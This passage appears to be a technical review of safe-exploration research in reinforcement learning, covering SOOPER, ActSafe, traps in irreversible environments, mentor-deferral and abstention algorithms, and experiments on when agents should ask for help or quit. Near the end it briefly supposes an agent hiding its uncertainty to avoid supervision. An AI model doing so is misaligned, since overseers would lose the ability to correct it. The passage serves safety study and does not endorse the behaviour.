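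Planning alone would contribute about I^(3/2)√K, so in this proof the safety test multiplies the bound by I², which is 100 when I is 10. The hidden constant also grows with the inverse square of the optimal policy's margin, so halving the margin quadruples the bound. Wendl and colleagues do not prove a matching lower bound.

The average loss per episode goes to zero only if I grows more slowly than K^(1/7), which holds for very smooth dynamics but not for rougher ones. Even if I stayed at 10, the formula would give a loss below 1 per episode only after ten million episodes, leaving out constants. The proof assumes that the backup draws its actions at random from a normal distribution, although the theorem is stated for a backup that chooses one fixed action per state. With two controls ranging from −1 to 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, one of the omitted constants contains a factor of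 about 9 million, and the bound contains its square.

### When the backup is poor

A backup that earns little reward lowers the reward in early episodes but doesn't stop the agent from eventually finding the optimum, whereas a backup that is bad at getting out of trouble can. Suppose the optimal policy drives through a gap between two tyres at a cost of 1, but the backup would hit both tyres, at a cost of 12, if it had to take over in the gap. With a limit of 10, the gap fails the safety test however well the agent knows the track. Wendl and colleagues explain that SOOPER then converges to the best policy from which it can always hand over safely. The rover's situation is similar, because it can't cross a gap to reach the safe ground beyond.

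Chance can have the same effect even with a good backup. The proof requires the optimal policy to keep a positive margin in every possible run. Wendl and colleagues derive this from the policy's expected cost being below the limit, but an average doesn't guarantee a margin in each run. Suppose the best route costs 2 in calm runs and 14 in unlucky ones, and the two are equally likely. Its expected cost is 8, which is within the limit of 10. In an unlucky run, SOOPER would hand over to the backup as the accumulated cost approached 10, even with a perfect model, and would lose whatever extra reward the best route offered. The regret theorem therefore seems to need a stronger condition than the one it states.

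The safety guarantee no longer applies if the backup policy itself breaks the limit. Wendl and colleagues tested weaker backups, but only cautious ones. They trained three for a navigation task, with different degrees of caution and different initial rewards. SOOPER stayed within the limit with all three and reached about the same final reward each time.

The choice of backup also affects how quickly the agent learns. In another navigation test, the researchers reduced the goal's radius from 0.3 to 0.15, which made it harder to find. An agent with a simple braking manoeuvre as its backup stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose backup could already reach the larger goal. Agents that started their learned policy from scratch didn't succeed within 200 episodes.

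### Tests in simulation and on a race car

The main comparison used five simulated tasks: a walking humanoid, a two-legged walker, the pole on a cart, a robot that steers around hazards, and the race car. In each task, the physics differed from what the backup had trained on. For the two-legged walker, for example, the researchers changed the torso length and motor strength. They ran every method five times and estimated rewards and costs from batches of 128 trajectories.

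All methods started from the same initial policy. SAILR, an earlier safe exploration algorithm, also hands control to a backup policy. CRPO and a primal-dual method aim for a final policy that meets the limit, but they may exceed it during learning. SOOPER's largest measured average cost stayed within the limit in all five tasks. In each task, its final reward equaled or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit.

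| Further test | Source of the backup | Result for SOOPER |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, seen through 64 × 64 pixel images | Simulation with different physics | Within the limit, near-optimal reward |
| Navigation around hazards | 2 million recorded steps | Within the limit, higher reward than all rivals |
| Real race car | Simulator with simple physics | Within the limit, about twice the backup's reward |
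| Real race car | 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving | Within the limit, higher reward than the backup |

The real car is remote-controlled and receives 60 commands per second. Delays in its motors and in the cameras that track it make its movements harder to predict. Wendl and colleagues repeated each experiment on the car five times.

They also added random noise of up to 0.25 to every action in the simulated tasks, where actions range from −1 to 1. SOOPER stayed within the limits without losing much reward, although the backups had trained without this noise. The two adjustable weights, the uncertainty penalty and the exploration bonus, mattered more. A larger uncertainty penalty made the agent meet the limit more reliably but lowered its rewards. The agent stayed close to the backup's behaviour when the exploration bonus was too small, and wasted episodes on exploration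 when it was too large.

### Learning the model first and the task later

ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, separates these goals. Its known safe region is a set of policies, which could come from a simulator or demonstrations. In the first stage, it ignores reward and runs, in each episode, the provably safe policy that should take the robot where the model is least certain. It then updates the model and the set of safe policies. After a fixed number of episodes, it starts to maximise reward.

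In the theory, ActSafe adds a policy to the safe set if it is similar enough to one already there. It takes the pessimistic cost of the known policy and adds an allowance for the difference in their actions. If the sum is within the limit, the new policy is safe. For H steps, costs of at most 1 and Lipschitz constants of 1, an action difference of x at every step adds up to

H(x + Hx/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With 100 steps, a noise level of 0.1 and a slack of 10, the actions may differ by only about 0.0001. The theoretical version would therefore expand the safe set in minute steps. The practical version skips this comparison and checks whether a policy's own pessimistic cost is within the limit.

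As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, ActSafe is safe in every episode. The first stage is long enough once its number of episodes, K₀, satisfies

K₀/(Iβ⁴) ≥ c(m + 1)H⁶/ε²,

where β is the width of the confidence intervals, m is the number of times the safe set has grown, and c depends on the noise, the number of state variables and the largest reward or cost. The policy it then chooses is within ε of the best one that m expansions can reach. The conditions are similar to those for SOOPER, but ActSafe needs no assumption about what its initial policies cost in states they wouldn't normally visit.

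Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the required number of episodes by at least 64. With 100 steps, a reward of at most 1 per step and ε = 10, the formula gives ten billion episodes even if every other factor is 1. In the experiments closest to the theory, As and colleagues let the agent explore for ten episodes. ActSafe incurred no safety cost while learning to control a pendulum and a pole on a cart. A version without the pessimistic cost estimate and OPAX, an exploration algorithm without a safety limit, both incurred safety costs but ended with higher rewards than ActSafe.

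As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process in ActSafe with several neural networks for robots that learn from camera images. In navigation tasks, averaged over ten runs, ActSafe exceeded the safety limits far less than three earlier methods. It earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA, but with a much lower safety cost. In three tasks that rewarded the robot only for reaching the goal, ActSafe clearly outperformed a version that pursued reward from the start, and broke the limit once.

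ActSafe's theorem covers the final policy's reward but allows any loss of reward during the first stage, while SOOPER's theorem covers the whole run. Wendl and colleagues didn't compare SOOPER with ActSafe, so their experiments don't show how much reward loss an agent avoids by combining the two stages.

### Adding up the harm

The two papers also measure the cost of exploration differently. Wendl and colleagues report the highest average cost per episode at any point in training, which shows whether the agent broke the limit. In the pendulum and cart tests, As and colleagues add up all the costs during learning. Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, in 2019. It introduced the cost per step over all of training as a standard measure.

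These measures can rank the same robots differently. Suppose two robots each train for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The steady robot has a cost of 20 in every episode. The erratic one has a cost of 10 in 90 episodes and 60 in the other ten.

| Measure | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Cost per step | 0.020 | 0.015 |
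| Highest cost in an episode | 20 | 60 |
| Total amount above the limit | 0 | 350 |

The erratic robot does less harm overall but breaks the limit ten times. Which robot is better depends on whether the limit marks a real danger, such as the temperature at which a motor burns out, or was chosen to keep total harm low.

All four figures also depend on what a cost of 1 stands for. In Safety Gym's navigation tasks, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends in a hazard zone. Twenty crossings of one step each therefore have the same total cost as one stay of 20 steps, although the long stay may be worse if the hazard is heat or radiation. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to record how long each unsafe stretch lasts. The race car's cost does reflect severity, because it is proportional to the car's kinetic energy when it touches a tyre, so hitting a tyre at twice the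 speed incurs four times the cost.

Some harm may occur before measurement starts. In the camera experiments with ActSafe, each robot first collected data for 200,000 steps without a penalty for unsafe behaviour. The ActSafe paper treats this as a stand-in for supervised practice, and it made up less than 5% of all the data. But a robot that incurred a cost of 1 every 20 steps would accumulate a cost of 10,000 over this period. Harm may also have occurred while collecting the recorded data that SOOPER's backup policies learn from, and neither the theorem nor the cost measured during learning would include it.

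### Where the implementations depart from the proofs

SOOPER's safety proof assumes that its error bars contain the true values. The tested version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among a group of neural networks. Wendl and colleagues found this reliable in practice, but networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If they all predict that the car will grip a wet patch where it will actually slide, their disagreement is small, and so is the penalty. ActSafe's camera version has the same weakness.

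The theorem and the experiments also set the penalty's weight differently. The theorem uses a formula. With γ = 0.99, six state variables, a noise level of 0.1, intervals two standard deviations wide and the remaining constants set to 1, the weight is about 6,800. A model uncertainty of just 0.001 per step would then add about 680 to the estimated cost of an episode, although the true discounted cost can't exceed 100. The backup would stay in control almost all the time. In the experiments, the researchers chose the weight themselves, so the estimate isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true cost.

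Some tests also don't meet other assumptions of the theory. The regret proof assumes that the agent finds the best policy exactly, but the networks approximate it after a fixed number of updates. The real car responds to commands with a delay, so its next movement depends on earlier commands as well as the current one. The theorem bounds discounted cost, but the experiments report undiscounted sums. With γ = 0.99, a collision after 200 steps counts for 13% of its cost in the theorem and all of it in the measurements.

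SOOPER's record on the real car is therefore evidence about the implementation, without support from the theorem. The sample is also small. Even if none of the five runs with the simulator-trained backup exceeded the limit, the data would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a chance of up to 45% that a new run would exceed it.

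## Environments where a mistake cannot be undone: asking for help or abstaining

SOOPER can hand control to a backup policy at any step, and the Mars rover enters only ground that it can leave again. Without a way back, an agent may run into a trap and lose the reward for the rest of the run through one wrong step. No agent can guarantee low regret in such environments by trial and error alone, so researchers obtain bounds by giving the agent either a mentor who answers questions or the option of doing nothing without risk.

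### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a three-state MDP. From the start state, one action leads to Heaven, where the agent earns a reward of 1 in every later step, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns 0. The agent can't leave either state, and at the start it has no way to tell which action leads to which.

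Suppose the agent picks the first action with probability p. Its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)(T − 1) if that action leads to Heaven and p(T − 1) if it leads to Hell. These add up to T − 1, so the expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2 in at least one of the two worlds. With T = 1,000, that is 499.5, half of all the reward available. No algorithm can do better, because the agent has no data before its choice and can't use any data afterwards.

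In a bandit with the same two actions, the agent could try one, see the reward and switch, losing at most 1. Letting the agent wait at the start and earn 0.5 per step wouldn't solve the problem either, since waiting forever would also lose about half of the available reward.

Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. By this measure, an agent in Hell acts optimally, since every action there earns 0. One such measure is asymptotic optimality, which Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter introduced in 2011. It is a much weaker requirement than low regret, but an agent that meets it still comes to harm.

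### How thorough exploration destroys an agent

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that never restart. The environment can be any process whose probabilities a computer could calculate, so its rules may change over time and parts of it may be hidden. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy after a given history is its expected discounted future reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

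An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between the best possible value from its current position and the value of its own policy goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero.

The theorem applies to any event, including the agent's destruction. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with probability at least ε. For example, a rover might keep passing a steep slope that it could wreck itself by driving down. If such situations stop recurring, the event has become inaccessible.

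Cohen and colleagues also assume that the true environment has no Heaven, meaning no course of action has a value approaching 1. They then prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

The proof first shows that the agent must never stop trying everything. Suppose the rover drives down the slope n times and never again. Now consider a second environment that is identical until attempt n + 1, after which every reward is 1. This environment is also computable, so the agent must eventually act optimally in it. But the rover never makes attempt n + 1, so it sees and does the same things in both environments. In the second, it keeps passing up a value of 1 for a clearly lower one, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.

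The agent therefore repeats every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If each trip down the slope wrecks the rover with a probability of at least ε, its chance of surviving n trips is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 trips and 0.7% after 500, and it approaches zero as the number of trips grows.

The agent can escape destruction only by losing the ability to cause it, like a rover whose motors have failed. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally be able to damage itself. They accept that the word doesn't fit a chess program, which never had that ability. They prove the same result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, for opportunities that recur in a positive share of all steps.

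The theorem gives no time scale, so the agent might operate for centuries before the accident. But it shows that the usual assumption that the environment has no traps can't simply be dropped later. Three well-known agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments end up destroyed or incapacitated even if the environment contains a Heaven.

### Whether the agent should explore at all

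An asymptotically optimal agent has to allow for every computable environment, including those in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. An engineer could object that this is too strict, since such environments are too implausible to matter for a real robot. Ruling them out reduces how much the agent has to try, but where real doubt remains about a dangerous action, the agent must still either take the risk or go without learning what the action does.

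A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each possible environment, updates these probabilities with experience, and takes a risk only if doing so maximises its expected reward. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 and an unknown action that gives 0 at first but may start to give 1 at some point. Each reward counts 10% less than the one before. At the start there is a 25% chance that the unknown action already gives 1, and testing it once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed test at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give 1 is below 1%. Another test would lower the expected value to 0.46 or less, so the agent stops testing.

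Such an agent isn't asymptotically optimal, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. But how much it explores depends entirely on its initial beliefs, and almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of beliefs. An agent that starts out confident that steep slopes are harmless will drive down them.

Exploration can also be safe if the agent is uncertain only about things that can't hurt it. A person who orders an unfamiliar dish doesn't know whether they will like it but is confident that it isn't poisonous. The rover and ActSafe explore this way. To separate harmless uncertainty from dangerous uncertainty, they need prior knowledge, such as a limit on how quickly the ground can change.

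Cohen and colleagues conclude that a trusted mentor should do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, maximises expected reward under its current beliefs, but sometimes lets the mentor choose the action. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero. They also prove that the value of Mentee's policy eventually matches or exceeds the value of the mentor's. Mentee can still enter a trap when it acts on its own, because it may generalise wrongly from what it has seen.

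Mentee, an agent that can defer to a mentor, was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 in every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The test shows that the method works in the most favourable case, where the mentor knows every trap.

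### Asking only in unfamiliar states

Cohen and colleagues prove what happens in the limit but don't bound the agent's losses before then. Plaut and colleagues bound both the regret and the number of times the agent asks a mentor for help. Their agent never restarts, may face traps, and can encounter infinitely many states. When it asks, the mentor shows which action they would take in the current state. The agent never observes rewards. Regret is the gap between the mentor's expected total reward and the agent's from the same starting state, so it doesn't include losses that the mentor would also suffer.

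In the Heaven or Hell problem, this agent asks the mentor for help in the first step, copies the mentor's action and has no regret. In general, the agent treats an action as safe if the mentor has chosen it in a similar state, so the known safe region is empty at first and grows with each answer.

Bounding the risk of copying a mentor's earlier decision in a new state requires an assumption called local generalization. Suppose a delivery drone must decide whether to land, and only the wind speed matters. The mentor landed at 20 km/h, and the wind is now 21 km/h. Under this assumption, if the drone copies that decision, its crash risk exceeds that of the mentor's choice at 21 km/h by at most a constant L times the 1 km/h difference. With L = 0.002 per km/h, that is 0.2 percentage points. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far the current state is from earlier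 ones.

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one learning problem into a solution to a harder one.

The starting point is a standard algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and learns the right answer after every step. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies with complexity d, the algorithm makes only about d log k mistakes in k steps. (Plaut and colleagues also assume either that chance spreads the next state widely enough or that the set of policies is simple in a stricter sense.) In the first reduction, the agent asks at about k random steps out of T and learns only from those. The number of mistakes over the whole run is then about

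(T/k) d log k.

The second reduction adds a check for familiarity. In each step, the agent does the following:

1. It lets the prediction algorithm propose an action.
2. It searches its record of unfamiliar states for the nearest one in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If this state is more than a distance ε away, or there is none, it asks the mentor, copies the answer and adds the current state to the record.
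4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

If a mistaken action passes the check, the mentor took the same action in a situation within distance ε of the current one, so the mistake adds at most Lε to the risk. The total added risk is therefore at most Lε times the number of such mistakes. If the drone makes ten of them with ε = 1 km/h, they add at most 2 percentage points.

The third reduction goes from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, with the same algorithm. Let x be the bound on the total added risk. In the worst case, an agent that departs from the mentor's path ends up in Hell while the mentor is in Heaven, and loses 1 unit of reward in every remaining step. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent loses at most Tx in expectation from reaching worse states, and at most x from taking worse actions in the states it reaches. The regret is therefore at most (T + 1)x.

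### Why the total risk has to shrink

In most of the earlier cases, it was enough for regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step went to zero. This isn't enough when each step carries a risk of catastrophe. Let μₜ be the probability that the agent's action in step t avoids catastrophe, and mₜ the same probability for the action the mentor would take in that state. The agent's chance of getting through the whole run is the product of all the μₜ. Plaut and colleagues therefore define a multiplicative regret,

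E[log(m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T) − log(μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T)].

Suppose the mentor never causes a catastrophe, and the agent causes one with probability 1/T at each step in a run of T steps. Over 10,000 steps, the risk per step is only 0.01%, but the agent has a 37% chance of surviving the run. Over a million steps, the risk per step is 100 times smaller, but the chance of survival is still 37%. The average regret per step goes to zero as T grows, while the total stays at about 1. The chance of catastrophe goes to zero only if the total does too. The reward bound of (T + 1)x has the same requirement, since it grows more slowly than T only if x shrinks toward zero.

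Losses can't disappear during a run, so a shrinking total may seem impossible. But the agent knows T in advance and is stricter from the first step if the run is longer. Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of features that describe a state. With one feature, the agent accepts a distance of 0.01 for a run of 10,000 steps and only 0.001 for a million steps. The total added risk is then of order

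L T^(−1/(2n+2)) d log T,

which does go to zero, though very slowly if n is large.

### How many questions the agent asks

The number of questions is at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), multiplied by factors for the complexity of the policies and the range of states the agent visits. The table leaves out these factors. The bound grows more slowly than T, so the share of steps in which the agent asks goes to zero.

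| Features | Share of steps with a question in a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The share rises because each additional feature multiplies the number of situations in which the agent might need an answer. The regret bound contains the same power of T, multiplied by Ld log T. Even with two features and L = d = 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss in a run of a million steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that records from before deployment could replace many of the questions.

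Two earlier 2019 results, one by Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and colleagues and one by Vanessa Kosoy, also use outside help to bound regret in environments with traps. Both assume a finite number of states, so the agent could ask about each one in a long enough run. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward with a mediocre mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Plaut and colleagues measure their agent only against its mentor, so if the mentor enters a trap in one run out of ten, an agent that does the same has no regret.

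### Abstaining when nobody can help

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow to consult. *Learning When Not to Learn* models an agent that can always abstain instead. In each round, the agent receives an input, such as a patient's scan, and either abstains or commits, meaning it follows a policy it learned earlier. Abstaining is the known safe region here and always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. An agent that abstains doesn't find out what it would have earned by committing.

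Inputs are independent draws from one distribution. A point called the origin stands for the situations the agent knows from training, and committing there has a positive reward. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is, and the reward for committing can change by at most L per unit of distance. Most methods with a safe fallback assume instead that a single violation can do only limited harm and that the fallback has some slack.

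Two impossibility theorems show what this assumption leaves open. One concerns agents that commit in the first round whatever the input. Suppose the input lies at distance 2 with probability 1/2, at distance 4 with probability 1/4, at distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward for committing is 1 minus L times the distance, the expected loss from the first commitment is also infinite. The same result holds for any distribution with an infinite average distance. With small changes, the proof also covers agents that commit with some fixed probability or wait a fixed number of rounds before committing.

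The other theorem shows that even a cautious agent cannot always avoid a large loss. Suppose every input lies at distance T, and committing always earns 1 in one world and 1 − LT in the other. The agent can learn which world it is in only by committing. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, a single commitment loses 999 in the bad world, and never committing loses 1,000 in the good one. If the two worlds are equally likely, the agent loses at least about 500 on average whatever it does, and far more if it keeps committing in the bad world. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with one very large loss in place of a permanent trap.

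### Bold inside a ball, cautious outside

If some inputs are close to the origin, the agent can learn from those. The algorithm in *Learning When Not to Learn* works as follows:

1. It divides the space of inputs into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)), and marks those that touch a ball of radius ln T around the origin.
2. It abstains on every input outside the marked cubes.
3. Inside a marked cube, it computes an optimistic estimate of the reward for committing. This is the average observed so far plus a margin for noise and for differences within the cube.
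4. If the estimate is below zero, it abstains in that cube for the rest of the run. Otherwise it commits.

Most algorithms in the earlier cases use a pessimistic estimate to decide whether a departure is allowed. This algorithm commits inside the ball until it has enough data to conclude that doing so is harmful. With noise of standard deviation 1 and 500,000 rounds, the formulas allow up to about 18 commitments in a cube with an average reward of −5, and up to about 440 in one with an average of −1. Smaller losses take longer to detect, and the agent may never rule out cubes with an average close to zero, but each commitment there loses little reward.

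The ball limits how much a single commitment can lose. With L = 1 and a million rounds, its radius is 13.8, so one commitment can lose about 13, while the best possible reward is 1. In the regret analysis, such a loss is bad but not catastrophic. A user who couldn't survive a loss of 5 couldn't use this radius, because the algorithm derives it from the length of the run, not from how much the user can bear to lose.

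The expected regret is of order

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ is the noise level and P is the probability that an input is at least that far from the origin. The first term is the loss from learning inside the ball. The second is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, P goes to zero as T grows, so the regret grows more slowly than T. In the impossible case above, P stays at 1 and the bound is no better than T.

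The first term is of little use for runs of ordinary length. An agent that always abstains never loses more than T, and with one feature, L = 1 and σ = 1, the first term falls below T only after about 500 million rounds, ignoring constants.

The simulations used a single feature and lasted up to 500,000 rounds, and each algorithm ran ten times. Inputs came either from a normal distribution with variance 5, where extreme values are very rare, or from a Cauchy distribution, where they are common. In half of the tests, committing always earned 1, and in the other half it earned 1 minus the distance.

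| Reward for committing | Normal inputs | Cauchy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | Cautious and standard algorithms both do well | Cautious and standard algorithms both do well |
| 1 minus the distance | Cautious and standard algorithms both do well | Cautious algorithm does well, standard one has very high regret |

The standard algorithm was a version of UCB that ignores how unfamiliar an input is. Caution made a decisive difference only when extreme inputs were common and committing on them was harmful. Always abstaining isn't a good substitute in that case, because committing is worthwhile at distances below 1. With Cauchy inputs, always abstaining forgoes an average reward of about 0.28 per round, or 140,000 over the longest run.

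Caution also loses reward when the earlier policy works everywhere. In a run of 500,000 rounds, about 5% of Cauchy inputs fall outside the ball, and the agent loses a reward of roughly 24,000 by abstaining on them. With normally distributed inputs, it loses almost nothing.

The model has no traps in the strict sense, because a long enough run can make up for any single loss. The algorithm must also know L and the noise level, and the agent can't improve the policy it commits to.

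A related question arises for methods of judging AI outputs that people can't easily evaluate themselves. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as an open problem whether such a method can "abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret on utility". The theorem for bandits doesn't settle this, because it assumes independent inputs and a known measure of distance, while AISI is partly concerned with adversarial settings that may also influence the oversight method. The agenda also notes that abstaining removes difficult cases from training. The bandit agent has the same problem, since it learns nothing about inputs on which it abstains.

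### Testing when agents should defer

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut summarises several experiments in which agents could ask for help or quit. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over walls and gaps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and by the end of training the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. It had learned to reach the wall, and its training gave it no way to tell that this was the wrong goal.

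The researchers then let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of the level. They compared several rules for when to ask for help, measuring how much reward the agent earned for a given share of levels with help. The baseline was to decide at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asks when its most likely action has a probability below a threshold, and under the other, it asks with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs didn't beat the baseline.

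The fixed-probability rule works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level for longer. If it asks for help with a probability of 1% per step, the chance that it has asked at least once is 39% after 50 steps and 87% after 200. The rule helps only if the agent does no harm while it pursues the wrong goal. Reaching the wall in CoinRun is harmless, but if it killed the agent, help would often come too late. Plaut considers even the best rules only moderately successful.

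In another experiment, 15 language models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets. For models fine-tuned for chat, the probability a model gave to its chosen answer was a poor estimate of how often it was right. That probability still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, and more so in more capable models. For example, if a model gave 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one, both numbers would be misleading as probabilities, but a rule that defers below 85% would catch every error. Designers therefore have to set the threshold from test data instead of assuming the model's probabilities are accurate.

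In a third experiment, 12 language models attempted 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which models use software tools over several steps. Each model attempted every task under three conditions: with the usual instructions, with a sentence saying that it could quit at any time, and with detailed instructions to quit whenever it couldn't rule out harm or lacked information. Another language model rated each attempt for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

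| Change from the usual instructions | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Told that it may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Told when it must quit | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The commercial models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families gained more in safety, 0.64 on average, though some also lost more in helpfulness. These gains are large for a few lines of text, but they may not come from quitting, because the detailed instructions also tell the model to watch for harm. The researchers hadn't yet tested a warning without the option to quit. The results come from one benchmark and date from 2025, so they describe older models.

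An agent with goals of its own might hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. Plaut accepts this and says that deferring is meant to be part of training an agent, not a way to catch one that already works against its developers.

### When the agent misjudges what is familiar

Both theorems assume that the agent measures distances between situations perfectly. The agent of Plaut and colleagues uses these distances to decide when to ask for help, so errors in them affect either safety or the number of questions.

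If the measured distances are half the true ones, a state that seems to be ε away may be 2ε away, and each mistake can add twice as much risk. If the measured distances are twice the true ones, the agent asks for help more often than it needs to. The bound on questions about unfamiliar states then grows by a factor of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of features, or about 1,000 for ten features.

A missing feature is more dangerous. Suppose the drone measures wind speed but not ice on its rotors. Ice forms on one flight in 100, and landing with it causes a crash half of the time. Because the wind speed is familiar, the drone lands without asking the mentor, who would have diverted it to a heated landing pad. Its chance of crashing within 200 flights is 63%, and a smaller ε wouldn't reduce it.

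Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case with X-rays. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry about the same cancer risk. If the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would not capture the difference between them. They argue that an agent only needs to notice unfamiliar states, which is easier than describing every state correctly, but acknowledge that reliable detection remains a major open problem.

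The CoinRun results suggest that unfamiliar inputs can be hard to detect. Moving the coin changes only a small part of the picture, and Plaut suspects that the detection methods failed because they were designed for more obvious changes. The agent that abstains can make the same error. If it places a dangerous input inside its ball, it commits, and if the true reward drops suddenly there, the theorem does not limit the loss.
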